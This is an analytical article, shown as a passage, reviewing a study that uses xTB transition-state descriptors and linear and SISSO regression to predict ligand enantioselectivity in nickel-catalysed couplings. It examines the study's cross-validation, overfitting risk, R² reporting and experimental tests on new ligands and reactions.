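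All three equations relied on electronic descriptors, and ligands that donate more electron density to the nickel were more selective. The chemists checked this by running the reaction with five ligands at temperatures from 0 to 60 °C to split the energy gap into a heat part (enthalpy) and a disorder part (entropy). The enthalpy difference grew as the ligands became more electron-donating, and it closely followed the computed charge on their nitrogen atoms (R² = 0.96). This correlation is based on only five ligands, but it comes from a separate experiment.

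They also computed the competing routes for L6 with DFT. Reductive elimination had a higher barrier than radical capture, which suggested that reductive elimination sets the handedness. Its two transition states differed by 1.7 kcal/mol, which corresponds to 89% e.e. The measured value for a similar product was 91%. DFT is not normally accurate enough to guarantee such close agreement, so some of it may be luck.

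### Replacing DFT with xTB

Gallarati and colleagues measured the same three stand-ins with xTB and added three structures from their own pipeline: the radical capture transition state, the nickel(III) intermediate and the reductive elimination transition state. This gave them six xTB models and three DFT models. They could isolate the effect of xTB's cruder approximations by comparing the two methods on the same stand-in, and the effect of modelling the reaction itself by comparing the six structures within xTB.

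The xTB descriptors gave highly predictive models, and the structures closer to the real reaction generally gave better ones. The best model used the reductive elimination transition state.

| Structure | Method | Adjusted R² |
|---|---|---|
| Free ligand | DFT | 0.68 |
| NiF₂ complex | DFT | 0.69 |
| Nickel–aryl complex | DFT | 0.74 |
| Reductive elimination transition state | xTB | 0.83 |

The comparison is rough because the first three figures are for the final equations from 2021, whereas 0.83 is an average. Gallarati and colleagues also report an average of 0.66 for the earlier free-ligand model and describe its predictive accuracy as limited.

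In 5 × 2 cross-validation, the reductive elimination model had a root-mean-square test error of 0.18 ± 0.02 kcal/mol, where the ± is the standard deviation across the tests. If the model predicts 75% e.e. for a ligand, an error of that size would put the real value at about 68% or 81%. The model is therefore accurate enough to separate poor ligands from good ones, but often not to rank the good ones.

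### The three-descriptor equation

The model comes down to one line:

ΔΔG‡ = 1.16 − 0.11η + 0.25V₁ − 0.26V₂

Here η is the hardness of the complex, the energy difference between the orbitals where it most easily loses and gains an electron. A hard complex resists electron transfer. V₁ is the buried volume within 2 ångströms of the flat carbon that will form the new bond, and V₂ is the buried volume within 4 ångströms of the carbon that becomes handed. All three are Boltzmann averages over the shapes of the transition state.

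The researchers normalised the descriptors, which usually means that zero is the average for the data set and one unit is one standard deviation. The constant is then simply the average energy gap for the 29 ligands. This explains why the best DFT equation, which uses entirely different descriptors, has the same constant:

ΔΔG‡ = 1.16 − 0.09(polarisability) + 0.17(charge on nitrogen) − 0.21(charge on a neighbouring carbon)

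For a ligand that is average on all three descriptors, the first equation predicts a gap of 1.16 kcal/mol, or about 75% e.e. at 25 °C. A ligand one unit better on each, with lower hardness, a more crowded flat carbon and a less crowded handed carbon, has a predicted gap of 1.16 + 0.11 + 0.25 + 0.26 = 1.78 kcal/mol, or about 91% e.e. A ligand one unit worse on each has a predicted gap of 0.54 kcal/mol, or about 43% e.e.

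Such a ligand may be hard to make. Adding bulk will often crowd both carbons, and the two crowding terms then almost cancel, so one extra unit of each changes the gap by just −0.01. Crowding one carbon without crowding the other helps, but a chemist could hardly tell from a drawing alone whether a ligand does this.

The equation also differs from the 2021 account of the reaction, in which Lau and colleagues concluded that differences between the ligands were mainly electronic, not steric. In the new equation, each of the two crowding terms has more than twice the weight of the hardness term. Gallarati and colleagues suggest that the hardness term may reflect the earlier finding about electron-donating ligands, or a link between faster reductive elimination and better selectivity.

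The two accounts may be compatible. Lau and colleagues proposed that electron-donating ligands lead to a later transition state, one that looks more like the product. The two carbons would then be closer together, and each would fill more of the space around the other, so some of the crowding could be an electronic effect. But the 29 results cannot settle this, and two equations with very different descriptors fit them fairly well, which is a reason for caution in interpreting either.

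### Which improvements are significant

Gallarati and colleagues used analysis of variance, which tests whether several averages differ by more than their scatter would explain, and found that the models' test errors were not all equal. They report that the reductive elimination model improved on two of the DFT models, those for the free ligand and the NiF₂ complex. They also report a significant difference between the models for the two transition states (P = 0.011). If those two models were equally good, a difference at least this large would turn up about 1% of the time.

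The article doesn't claim a significant improvement over the strongest competitor, the DFT model of the nickel–aryl complex. The safest conclusion is that xTB descriptors of the right structure do about as well as DFT descriptors of a good stand-in, and possibly better. This is still useful to chemists because xTB is so much faster.

The P value also calls for caution. Nine models allow 36 pairwise comparisons, and without a correction for the number of tests, a few would probably fall below 0.05 by chance. The ten test errors for each model also come from different splits of the same 29 ligands, so they are not independent, and statistical tests that treat them as independent tend to exaggerate significance.

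Even so, the comparison between the two transition states is the most convincing of the set. Both structures contain the same atoms and supply about the same number of descriptors, so a lucky choice of descriptors should help both models equally. The better model was also the one built on the step that the 2021 calculations had identified as setting the handedness. Gallarati and colleagues propose using such comparisons as an indirect way to find that step. The result could also arise because xTB describes radical capture less accurately, which would weaken the radical-capture model whichever step sets the handedness.

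### Could the pattern be luck?

The risk of a lucky fit is serious here too, because the 756 descriptors per structure can form about 72 million sets of three, and there are only 29 ligands to fit. Adjusted R² doesn't correct for this, since it adjusts only for the three descriptors in the final equation and not for the hundreds rejected during the search.

A rough calculation estimates how many models would fit well by chance. Suppose that none of the 756 descriptors were related to selectivity. Standard regression theory gives the probability that any one set of three would still reach a given R², and multiplying that by the 72 million possible sets gives the number expected to reach it by chance. That number is about three for an adjusted R² of 0.74 but only about 0.016 for 0.83, or odds of roughly one in sixty. Chance alone is therefore unlikely to explain the best model. This calculation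 assumes that the 0.83 model was fitted to all 29 ligands; with fewer, a chance fit would be more likely.

A mixture of chemistry and luck is much more plausible. Suppose two genuine descriptors explain 77% of the variation. Adding the best of 754 meaningless descriptors, if they were all independent, would typically explain about a third of the rest, raising R² to 0.85 and adjusted R² to 0.83. Many of the actual descriptors are near-duplicates, so the increase would be somewhat smaller, but it would still make a decent model look like a very good one.

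Cross-validation helps only partly. Lau and colleagues used nested cross-validation because leaving out one or two ligands at a time, as chemists often do with small data sets, trains the model on nearly all the data and can make it look better than it is. They then chose the equation that ranked first in the most divisions of the data. A descriptor that performs well only because of two or three unusual ligands would tend not to be selected under this rule, because those ligands keep moving between the training and test groups. Gallarati and colleagues used the same scheme.

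By the end, however, all 29 ligands have influenced the choice of descriptors. The description suggests that the 5 × 2 test starts from the chosen equation, refitting the weights on each half but keeping the descriptors. If so, the error of 0.18 kcal/mol tests the weights fairly but the descriptors leniently.

The make-up of the data set is also a concern, because Lau and colleagues found that the main axis of variation among their descriptors separated BiOx from BiIm ligands, mostly by electronic properties. Part of an equation's score could therefore come just from telling the two classes apart. The benchmark did not include the harder test of predicting results for a ligand class absent from the data.

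### The 2018 dispute over random descriptors

Doyle's group had already been through a public argument about whether a model had learned any chemistry. In *Predicting Reaction Performance in C–N Cross-Coupling Using Machine Learning* (2018), Ahneman, Estrada and colleagues predicted the yields of a palladium-catalysed reaction in the presence of additives that might interfere with it. They described each ingredient with computed descriptors and used a random forest, a method that combines many decision trees. The random forest predicted yields considerably better than linear regression.

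Kangway Chuang and Michael Keiser of the University of California, San Francisco, replaced the chemical descriptors with random numbers and trained the same kind of model. According to Chemistry World, it performed almost as well as the original. In their *Comment on “Predicting reaction performance in C–N cross-coupling using machine learning”* (2018), they argued that the original tests could not distinguish a model that used chemical information from one that used random numbers.

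The experiment's design helps explain how random numbers could do so well. *Dataset Design for Building Models of Chemical Reactivity* (Raghavan, Haas and colleagues, 2023), which Doyle and Sigman co-wrote, describes the data as 4,140 reactions that combined 15 aryl halides, 23 additives, four catalysts and three bases. Each additive therefore appeared in 180 reactions. A random number assigned to each additive is enough to identify it, so a model can learn that reactions with a particular additive usually give low yields without knowing anything about the molecule.

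Doyle's group replied in *Response to Comment on “Predicting reaction performance in C–N cross-coupling”* (2018) that the chemical descriptors did significantly better on out-of-sample predictions. A label that only identifies an additive doesn't help a model predict results for additives missing from its training data. Jesús Estrada, one of the group's researchers, added that a proper test needs compounds with extreme results, because a random model can do reasonably well on average ones. Olexandr Isayev, a chemist outside both groups, told Chemistry World that the truth probably lay between the two groups' positions.

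The name-tag problem cannot arise in the same way in the 29-ligand benchmark, because each ligand appears only once and the model has no earlier result for a ligand in the test half. The remaining danger is that the chosen descriptors may fit the data by luck, and the remedy Chuang and Keiser had in mind would work for that too. A researcher could shuffle the 29 selectivities among the ligands, repeat the whole search for descriptors, and count how often the shuffled data gave a model as good as the one from the real data.

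The 2026 article describes nested cross-validation, the 5 × 2 test and analysis of variance for the benchmark, but no control with random descriptors or shuffled selectivities. The Boruta step in the later models compares real descriptors with scrambled copies, but only to decide which descriptors to keep. The descriptors and scripts are public, so the full control would be easy to run.

Evidence from another reaction makes it more plausible that descriptors based on the mechanism help when data are scarce. *Mechanism-based features*, the January 2026 preprint, studied a Heck reaction that attaches a carbon group to a sugar and found that such descriptors gave better predictions of whether reactions would work. These descriptors encoded chemists' knowledge of the mechanism and were meant to complement quantum-chemical ones, so the preprint supports using mechanism-based descriptors in general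 more than it supports using xTB transition states.

It also dealt with yield, which is harder to predict than selectivity. Raghavan and colleagues point out that yield depends on several successive steps, side reactions, when the chemist stops the reaction and how much product is lost in purification. Most of these complications don't affect selectivity, and chemists can measure it more precisely. Mechanistic descriptors might therefore help even more with selectivity, but the size of the gain in the sugar reaction can't be used to predict the gain in nickel couplings.

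## First case: finding a better ligand for products that came out poorly

The benchmark compared 29 ligands on a single product, but chemists want a reaction to work with many pairs of partners. Gallarati and colleagues therefore went back to the styrene oxide coupling to see whether they could use its published results to find better ligands for the products that had formed with poor selectivity.

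### A mostly empty table

Chemists developing a reaction normally choose one pair of partners as a model and try many ligands on it. They then use the best ligand with many other partners to show how widely the reaction applies. This saves a lot of work, but that ligand may not be the best for those other partners. In *Deconvoluting Nonlinear Catalyst–Substrate Effects in the Intramolecular Dirhodium-Catalyzed C–H Insertion*, Souza, Miller and colleagues (2023) describe a rhodium-catalysed ring closure in which seemingly minor changes to the starting material gave very different selectivities under the same conditions.

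The 2021 work on styrene oxides followed the usual pattern. Lau and colleagues tried 29 ligands on the model product, which they numbered 3, and used the ligand L6 for everything else. They made 16 products from different aryl iodides, including the model product, and eight more from different epoxides. A full table of 29 ligands and 24 products would have 696 cells, and their results fill 52 of them, or 7.5%:

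| | Product 3 | 23 other products |
|---|---|---|
| L6 | 1 result | 23 results |
| 28 other ligands | 28 results | 644 empty cells |

The filled cells form one row and one column, so the table has no two ligands that have each made the same two products. A chemist would need at least that to see directly that the best ligand depends on the partners. The information about how ligands and partners interact therefore has to come from the computed structures. The column shows how selectivity changes when the ligand makes the nickel complex more crowded, and the row shows how it changes when the partners do. The equations assume that a given amount of crowding has the same effect whichever molecule causes it.

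The table also covers only reactions that worked. It leaves out aryl iodides with a group right next to the iodine because they gave only traces of product. The model predicts selectivity, not yield, so a ligand it recommends could still give very little product.

Gallarati and colleagues trained their five averaged equations on all 52 results. Each equation used four of the 1,251 descriptors. The averaged model fitted its training data with a mean absolute error of 0.17 kcal/mol.

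### No better ligand among the original 29

The targets were product 16, which contains a pyridine ring, and product 23, which has an ester group and a trifluoromethyl group. L6 had given them 78% and 74% e.e., compared with 89% for the model product. These values correspond to energy gaps of about 1.24 and 1.13 kcal/mol, compared with 1.69 for the model product.

The model predicted that none of the other 28 ligands would beat L6 for either product. It predicted the same for four more products from the 2021 paper (15, 17, 22 and 26).

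The researchers then tested the model on combinations from the empty part of the table, using four BiOx and five BiIm ligands. After excluding a ligand that dissolved poorly, they had nine usable results, three for product 16 and six for product 23. The e.e. values ranged from 39% to 71%, so every ligand did worse than L6, as predicted. The mean absolute error was 0.16 kcal/mol. For a predicted e.e. of 60%, an error of that size would put the real value at about 51% or 68%.

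These results support the model, but simpler approaches could also have led to the advice to keep L6. A chemist who trusted the winner from the model pair would have kept it. An older equation with separate terms for ligand and partners would also have predicted the best result with L6, provided L6 came first on the model pair. The model's predictions would have been more impressive if one had contradicted the original ranking and an experiment had confirmed it.

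### SISSO, a nonlinear alternative

The five equations gave quite different predictions for the nine new reactions, with standard deviations of 0.20 to 0.39 kcal/mol. The researchers therefore tried a second kind of model, using the SISSO (sure independence screening and sparsifying operator) algorithm.

*SISSO* (Ouyang, Curtarolo and colleagues, 2017) introduced the algorithm to predict the properties of materials. It combines ordinary descriptors through simple operations, such as adding, multiplying, dividing, squaring and taking logarithms, then combines the results again. A check on the units removes meaningless combinations, such as a size plus an energy. In the paper's main test, 23 starting descriptors grew to about 100 billion candidates in three rounds.

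To narrow down the candidates, SISSO next ranks them by how strongly each one correlates with the measured property and puts the top ones in a pool. The highest-ranked candidate gives a one-descriptor equation. SISSO then ranks all the candidates again by how strongly they correlate with that equation's errors, and adds the new top ones to the pool. It tries every pair in the pool and keeps the pair that fits best, which may not include the descriptor from the first equation. The same procedure gives equations with three or more descriptors. According to *Data-Centric Heterogeneous Catalysis*, the final equation usually has fewer than four.

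The final equation is still a weighted sum, but its terms can be nonlinear. For example, a term can multiply the width of a group by the charge on a carbon atom, so that width matters more when the charge is large.

With so many candidates, some will fit by luck. Ouyang and colleagues quote a rule for how many measurements are needed to identify the best set of descriptors almost certainly:

N ≥ k × n × ln(M)

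N is the number of measurements, n the number of descriptors in the equation, M the number of candidates, and k a constant between about 1 and 10. With 52 reactions and four descriptors, the study's original 1,251 candidates satisfy the rule only if k is below about 1.8. A million candidates would break it even with k = 1. An equation that breaks the rule can still predict well, because a slightly wrong set of descriptors may predict nearly as well as the best one. But breaking the rule is a reason not to draw many conclusions about the chemistry from the terms SISSO selects. Ouyang and colleagues also found that, with 82 materials, equations with two descriptors gave the lowest cross-validation error.

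Sigman's group had already had success with SISSO on the rhodium reaction. Souza and colleagues first fitted a linear equation, which had a root-mean-square error of 0.48 kcal/mol on reactions kept aside for testing. SISSO reduced this to 0.21. (The selectivity in question was between products that differ in shape but are not mirror images.)

The improvement was much smaller for the nickel coupling:

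| | Linear | SISSO |
|---|---|---|
| **52 training reactions** | | |
| Mean absolute error (kcal/mol) | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| Root-mean-square error (kcal/mol) | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| R² | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| **Nine new reactions** | | |
| Mean absolute error (kcal/mol) | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| Root-mean-square error (kcal/mol) | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| R² | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| Disagreement among equations (kcal/mol) | 0.20–0.39 | 0.04–0.23 |

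One likely reason is that Souza and colleagues described the catalyst and the starting material separately, so their model had to multiply descriptors together to represent how the two interact. The nickel descriptors come from structures that already contain both the ligand and the partners, so SISSO has less to add.

SISSO agreed with the linear model that none of the original ligands would improve product 16 or 23.

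### Why the smaller error comes with the lower R²

On the nine new reactions, SISSO has the smaller errors but also the lower R², which looks like a contradiction. Under a common definition, it would be one. *Integrating computational lead optimization diagnostics with analog design and candidate selection*, a paper on predicting the potency of drug candidates, gives that definition as:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared deviations of the measured values from their average)

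The denominator depends only on the measurements, so it is the same for both models. The model with the smaller root-mean-square error therefore has the higher R².

The range of the results also rules this definition out for the linear model. The nine measured e.e. values correspond to energy gaps between about 0.49 and 1.05 kcal/mol. Even with the widest possible spread, about half the results at each end of that range, a root-mean-square error of 0.18 would limit R² to about 0.6, below the reported 0.76.

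The figure is almost certainly the squared correlation between the predicted and measured values, which measures how closely the points in a plot of one against the other follow a straight line. The line doesn't have to be the one where prediction equals measurement. Suppose three ligands have measured gaps of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. A model that predicts 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4 has a squared correlation of 1, although each prediction is off by 0.5. A model that predicts 0.6, 0.6 and 0.9 has a squared correlation of only 0.75, although it never misses by more than 0.1. *Comparison of various methods for validity evaluation of QSAR models* warns that a high r² does not by itself make a model valid. (QSAR models predict a compound's activity from its structure.)

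So R² doesn't measure error for the new reactions. The linear model's predictions fell closer to a straight line when plotted against the measured values, but SISSO's predictions were closer to the values themselves. Some of the linear model's error must also be systematic. For example, its predictions may have been generally too high or too low.

The training figures don't have this problem. The two definitions give the same number for an equation fitted to its own data by least squares, and averaging several such equations should change little. Both models' training figures also imply the same spread in the measured gaps, about 0.4 kcal/mol, as they should. The 0.75 and 0.82 can therefore be read as the share of the variation that each model accounts for.

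A small average error isn't enough on its own either. The errors are small partly because the nine results lie close together. If the results were evenly spaced between 0.49 and 1.05, guessing the midpoint every time would give a mean absolute error of about 0.16, the same as the linear model's, although nobody could have known the midpoint beforehand. The correlation is better evidence that the model can tell one ligand from another, but with only nine points it is very uncertain. By the standard formula, the 95% range for a squared correlation of 0.60 runs from about 0.05 to 0.90, so the difference between 0.60 and 0.76 means little.

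### Sixteen more ligands

Gallarati and colleagues next widened the search to 16 ligands outside the original set that were accessible in their laboratory. Thirteen were BiOx or BiIm ligands, and three were PyIm ligands, a class absent from the training data.

For product 16, the predicted gaps ranged from 0.32 to 1.04 kcal/mol, or about 26% to 70% e.e. All were below L6's 1.24, so the researchers ran no experiments and concluded that L6 was probably the best of the ligands they had considered. This conclusion is weaker than the one about the original set, because the best candidate's predicted gap was only 0.20 kcal/mol below L6's. That is only a little more than the model's average error, so one of the 16 candidates could still be better.

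For product 23, the predictions ranged from 0.70 to 1.50 kcal/mol. The linear and SISSO models both picked out three BiIm ligands as better than L6, and the researchers tested them:

| Ligand | Predicted gap (kcal/mol) | Predicted e.e. | Measured gap (kcal/mol) | Measured e.e. |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L6 (existing) | – | – | 1.13 | 74% |
| L65 | 1.45 ± 0.33 | 84% | 1.06 | 72% |
| L66 | 1.50 ± 0.18 | 85% | 1.47 | 85% |
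| L144 | 1.43 ± 0.21 | 84% | 1.02 | 70% |

L66 reduced the unwanted mirror-image form from 13% of the product to 7.5%, almost exactly as predicted. The other two ligands did slightly worse than L6.

Gallarati and colleagues call the gain from L66 modest and point out that earlier work had already optimised this reaction extensively, leaving little room for improvement. They also note that the gain of 0.34 kcal/mol is about twice the model's average error on new combinations, and that the prediction was difficult because the training data had no results for L66 and only one for product 23.

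The three ligands share the same skeleton and branched chains and differ only in the small groups on their benzene rings. The model predicted nearly the same gap for all three, within 0.07 kcal/mol, but the measured gaps differed by up to 0.45 kcal/mol. The model had identified a promising family of ligands but could not determine which was best. L66 did come first in the predictions, but by just 0.05 kcal/mol, far less than the stated uncertainty.

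Those uncertainties also look too small for this purpose. If the errors were normally distributed with the stated widths, L65 would have had about an 83% chance of beating L6, L66 a 98% chance and L144 a 92% chance. On average, about 2.7 of the three would then beat L6, but only one did. This is less surprising than it would be for three unrelated ligands, because these are so similar that their errors are probably correlated.

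All three predictions were too high, with an average error of 0.28 kcal/mol, against 0.16 for the nine earlier reactions. The way the researchers chose the ligands probably contributed, because the highest of 16 predictions are more likely than the rest to be too high. Anyone who uses such a model to choose the best candidates should expect them to do somewhat worse than predicted.

One success in three attempts is still useful when each attempt is a single reaction. It is unclear how much the model contributed to that success, because an experienced chemist might also have guessed that relatives of L6 were worth trying, and the main text gives no results for ligands chosen by hand.

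### The 56 experiments avoided

Gallarati and colleagues calculate that a chemist without a model would have needed 56 experiments to show that no original ligand beats L6 for either product. The chemist would have had to test each of the 28 other ligands on both products.

The researchers ran nine of the 56 combinations to check the model, leaving 47 untested. The nine results alone would not justify skipping the rest. Even if they had picked the nine at random, seeing no improvement among them would be compatible, at the usual 95% level, with as many as 14 better combinations among the 56. The case for stopping therefore depends mostly on the accuracy of the model's predictions, which the nine tests support only over a fairly narrow range of selectivities.

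The saving of 56 is also relative to an exhaustive search, which few chemists would carry out for two products in a table of 24. Most would accept 74% or try a handful of ligands. A more realistic benefit is that they can use the model to judge when trying more ligands is unlikely to help. Gallarati and colleagues note that chemists find it hard to recognise when a product's own structure prevents high selectivity, even with a ligand optimised for the reaction. For product 16, the predictions suggest keeping the ligand and changing something else, such as the solvent or the temperature, though the model can't predict which change would work.

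## Second case: predicting reactions and ligand classes the model had not seen

The styrene oxide model used 52 results for one kind of coupling. A chemist starting on a new coupling has no results for it, but other groups have often published some for related reactions. In their second case study, Gallarati and colleagues pooled published results from several nickel couplings, fitted one model to each pool, and used the models to predict results for reactions and ligands that were not in the training data.

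### Two pools of published reactions

The first pool contains reactions A to C and the second contains D to G. Within each reaction, only the ligand changes. The researchers kept reaction H out of both pools for a final test.

| Reaction | Partner that supplies the handed carbon | Other partner | Ligands |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | alkylbenzene | aryl bromide | 25 |
| B | alkylbenzene | carboxylic acid | 11 |
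| C | alkylbenzene | alkenyl bromide | 4 |
| D | aziridine | aryl iodide | 21 |
| E | aziridine | alkenyl bromide | 11 |
| F | benzylic chloride | heteroaryl iodide | 6 |
| G | benzylic chloride | alkenyl bromide | 8 |
| H | aziridine | alkyl bromide | 17 |

Aryl and heteroaryl halides have a halogen atom attached to a flat ring, while alkenyl bromides have a bromine atom attached to a carbon in a double bond. A benzylic carbon is attached directly to a benzene ring.

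The alkylbenzene in A to C is ethylbenzene (a benzene ring with a two-carbon tail) or the same molecule with a second ring attached. It has no halogen to lose, so a light-driven catalyst first produces bromine atoms, which pull a hydrogen atom off the benzylic carbon. This leaves a radical, which the nickel captures.

Selectivity varies a lot in these reactions, even between ligands of the same class. Cheng, Lu and Lu (2019), in *Enantioselective benzylic C–H arylation via photoredox and nickel dual catalysis*, developed reaction A. A BiOx ligand gave a 69:31 mixture, and one BiIm ligand gave 62.5:37.5. Another BiIm ligand, with benzene rings on its outer nitrogens, gave 92.5:7.5, and the best of this type reached 95:5. The first two BiIm ligands differ in selectivity by about 1.2 kcal/mol. For reaction B, which makes ketones, Huan, Shu and colleagues (2021), in *Asymmetric benzylic C(sp3)−H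 acylation via dual nickel and photoredox catalysis*, chose a BOX ligand that gave 94% e.e.

The ligand counts for A to C add up to 40, but the text of the 2026 article gives 38 reactions. Two ligands may have been left out before modelling, and the difference is too small to change any conclusion. For D to G, both counts are 46.

The second pool is harder because both partners vary. The aziridine in D and E resembles styrene oxide with a nitrogen atom in place of the oxygen. *Nickel/biimidazole-catalyzed electrochemical enantioselective reductive cross-coupling of aryl aziridines with aryl iodides* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced reaction D, which uses an electric current to regenerate the nickel instead of the metal powder earlier chemists had used. The best ligand was a BiIm, which gave 90% e.e. *Nickel-Catalyzed Enantioselective Electrochemical Reductive Cross-Coupling of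 Aryl Aziridines with Alkenyl Bromides* (Hu, Cheng-Sánchez and colleagues, 2023) reported reaction E, which also uses a current, but the best result, 92% e.e., came from a BOX ligand.

Reactions F and G come from Sarah Reisman's group. The review *Enantioselective synthesis of gem-diarylalkanes by transition metal-catalyzed asymmetric arylations (TMCAAr)* describes reaction F. For this reaction, the group used a BiOx ligand with branched seven-carbon chains (L3 in the 2026 article), which gave 90% e.e. The published ligands for reaction G were all BOX ligands.

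The four reactions form a two-by-two grid, in which an aziridine or a benzylic chloride is paired with either a flat ring or a double bond. The pool contains 37 ligands: 13 BiOx, 12 BiIm, 11 BOX and one PyOx. A table of 37 ligands and four reactions has 148 cells, of which 46 (31%) contain a result. It is much fuller than the styrene oxide table, but at least 28 ligands appear in only one reaction.

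### Leaving out a whole reaction

Ordinary cross-validation would be too easy a test here. It splits each reaction's results between the training and test groups, so the model has nearly always been trained on some results for the partners in the test. Gallarati and colleagues therefore also used leave-one-reaction-out testing. They removed every result for one reaction, retrained the averaged model on the other reactions, predicted the removed results, and repeated this for each reaction.

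| | A–C | D–G |
|---|---|---|
| **Fitted to the whole pool** | | |
| Mean absolute error (kcal/mol) | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| R² | 0.88 | 0.74 |
| **Leaving out one reaction** | | |
| Mean absolute error (kcal/mol) | 0.25 ± 0.09 | 0.24 ± 0.05 |
| R² | 0.79 ± 0.11 | 0.53 ± 0.27 |
| **Guessing the pool's average every time** | | |
| Mean absolute error (kcal/mol) | about 0.41 | about 0.36 |

The last row is an estimate from the published fits. For D to G, a root-mean-square error of 0.23 with an R² of 0.74 implies that the measured gaps have a standard deviation of 0.23/√(1 − 0.74), or about 0.45 kcal/mol. If the gaps follow a bell curve, always guessing the average is off by an average of about 0.8 times that. The same calculation for A to C starts from a root-mean-square error of 0.18. By this rough comparison, the models' errors were between a third and two-fifths smaller than those from always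 guessing the average.

The tests differ a lot in difficulty. When reaction A is left out, B and C supply only 15 results for fitting equations with four descriptors. That is fewer than four results per descriptor, while Haas and colleagues recommend 8 to 10. When C is left out, the model has plenty of training data but only four results to predict. Its mean absolute error on those four was 0.30 kcal/mol, which the researchers consider acceptable for a type of partner that the other two reactions lack.

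The grid makes the test easier in one respect for D to G, because the model has to predict a new combination of familiar types of partner. Leaving out G, for example, removes the combination of a benzylic chloride with an alkenyl bromide, but the training data still include benzylic chlorides in F and alkenyl bromides in E.

Even so, F and G were harder to predict than D and E. Gallarati and colleagues attribute this to the ligands, because D and E together cover several classes, whereas F has only BiOx ligands and G only BOX. When G is left out, every remaining result for a benzylic chloride involves a BiOx ligand, and the only BOX results are those from E, so the model has trouble separating the effect of the chloride from that of the ligand class. The small number of ligands is also a problem. With the six in reaction F, even an R² of 0.53 would not differ significantly from zero.

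The single PyOx ligand caused a similar problem. Although it was in the training data for reaction E, the equations' predictions for it varied by ±0.50 kcal/mol.

As in the earlier tests, these errors may be slightly too low if the left-out reaction had helped to choose the descriptors.

### New experiments in reactions D and G

Erin Bucci next ran 14 new couplings with ten ligands. Six were in reaction D, with four BOX and two BiIm ligands, and eight were in reaction G, with four BiOx, two BiIm and two BOX ligands. The pool had no BOX results for D and no BiOx or BiIm results for G, though it included all three classes with other partners.

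The four BOX ligands in reaction D gave too little product to use, which left ten results at most. On these, the model's mean absolute error was 0.29 kcal/mol, its root-mean-square error 0.36 and its R² 0.59. Five of the results show how uneven the predictions were:

| Reaction | Ligand | Predicted gap (kcal/mol) | Measured gap (kcal/mol) | Measured e.e. |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | L65 | 1.40 ± 0.44 | 0.94 | 67% |
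| D | L66 | 1.25 ± 0.30 | 1.73 | 90% |
| G | L63 | 1.15 ± 0.11 | 1.21 | 77% |
| G | L66 | 1.03 ± 0.12 | 0.97 | 68% |
| G | L3 | 0.85 ± 0.17 | 0.79 | 59% |

L3 is the researchers' main example of a ligand that becomes much less selective when one coupling partner changes. It gives 90% e.e. in reaction F, where a benzylic chloride couples with a heteroaryl iodide. In reaction G, which uses an alkenyl bromide instead of the iodide, the e.e. drops to 59%. The model predicted about 61%, although it had no results for any BiOx ligand in reaction G.

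Despite the drop, it may still be possible to make the product of reaction G selectively, since Hu and colleagues got 94% e.e. from a coupling of the same type with their BOX ligand. The best ligand class changes with the coupling partner, and a chemist who relied on the winner from reaction F would have started with the wrong class.

The prediction for L3 is unusually good, however. All three results for reaction G in the table are off by 0.06 kcal/mol. If there were ten usable results, the five that are not in the table must have been off by about 0.36 on average to produce the overall figure of 0.29.

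The two results for reaction D are also poor. The model ranked L65 above L66, but L66 was better by 0.79 kcal/mol. The styrene oxide model had also failed to distinguish between these two similar ligands.

Part of the error in reaction D may come from a change of method. The training results came from the electrochemical reaction, but the new tests used manganese powder, following an older procedure from *Nickel Catalyzed Enantioselective Reductive Cross Coupling of Styrenyl Aziridines* (Woods, Orlandi and colleagues, 2017). Gallarati and colleagues suggest that this change explains the larger uncertainties for BiIm ligands in this reaction. It could explain why the predictions were inaccurate, but not why the equations disagreed with each other by 0.30 to 0.44 kcal/mol, because the equations contain no information about the reaction conditions.

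The model also leaves out the solvent, although the pooled reactions used three different ones. The researchers accept that this may have weakened the correlations but conclude that describing the structures alone is enough for useful predictions.

A control experiment for reaction E shows how much conditions can matter. When Hu and colleagues kept the same ligand and partners but replaced the current and its accompanying reducing agent with manganese powder, the product went from a 96:4 mixture to 76:24. That is a loss of about 1.2 kcal/mol, four times the model's average error in the new tests. Hu's team suspects that side reactions involving organometallic compounds caused the drop. The model would give the same prediction for both versions of the reaction.

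### Ligands that gave almost no product

The four BOX ligands in reaction D gave yields below 10%, or less than one molecule of product for each nickel atom. A catalyst has to release its product and start again many times, so by that standard these ligands failed. The researchers left them out of the error calculation.

The model could not have predicted the failure because it estimates only the difference between two barriers, while the reaction's speed depends on their heights. Raising both barriers by 5 kcal/mol would leave the predicted e.e. unchanged but make that step about 4,600 times slower at 25 °C.

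A ligand can also fail before nickel forms any of the three structures the system models. Wang and colleagues found that one of their BiOx ligands gave 81% e.e. in reaction D but a yield below 5%. They think BiOx ligands bind nickel too weakly to keep it stable under the current. A solution of nickel with their best BiIm ligand turned from light green to reddish-brown within half an hour, while one with the BiOx ligand stayed colourless. Every structure in the 2026 pipeline already has the ligand in place, so the pipeline can't show whether the ligand would bind.

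A careful chemist might have predicted the BOX failures, because Wang and colleagues had already tried a bisoxazoline in this coupling and reported low yield and low selectivity. But BOX ligands are the best class for reaction E, which uses the same aziridine, so the results for E alone would have encouraged a chemist to try them.

Leaving out such results is reasonable, since a trace of product is a poor measure of a catalyst, but it limits the test. The only usable results in reaction D came from BiIm ligands, a class the training data already included for that reaction. All the evidence on classes new to a given pair of partners therefore comes from the six BiOx and BiIm ligands in reaction G.

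The researchers also appear to have applied a stricter rule to the new results than to the old ones. The training data include 21 ligands for reaction D, none of them BOX or PyOx. The whole pool has 12 BiIm ligands, so at least nine of the 21 must be BiOx. Wang and colleagues reported that every BiOx ligand they tried gave less than 5% yield with 10% nickel, or less than half a turnover. The rule for the new tests would have excluded them all. Selectivities measured on so little product are probably less reliable, which may have made reaction D harder to model.

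### Reaction H

The model's furthest extrapolation was to reaction H, which couples the aziridine with an alkyl bromide. The second partner in this reaction contributes a C(sp³) carbon, usually part of a flexible chain, whereas in all the training reactions it contributes a flat carbon. Lan, Han and colleagues had developed the reaction with a PyIm ligand in *Nickel-Catalyzed Enantioselective C(sp3)-C(sp3) Cross-Electrophile Coupling* (2024).

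Most of the ligands also came from classes with little or no training data. Of the 17, six were PyIm, which had no training results, and nine were PyOx, which had one out of 46. The other two, a BiOx and a BOX, came from well-represented classes.

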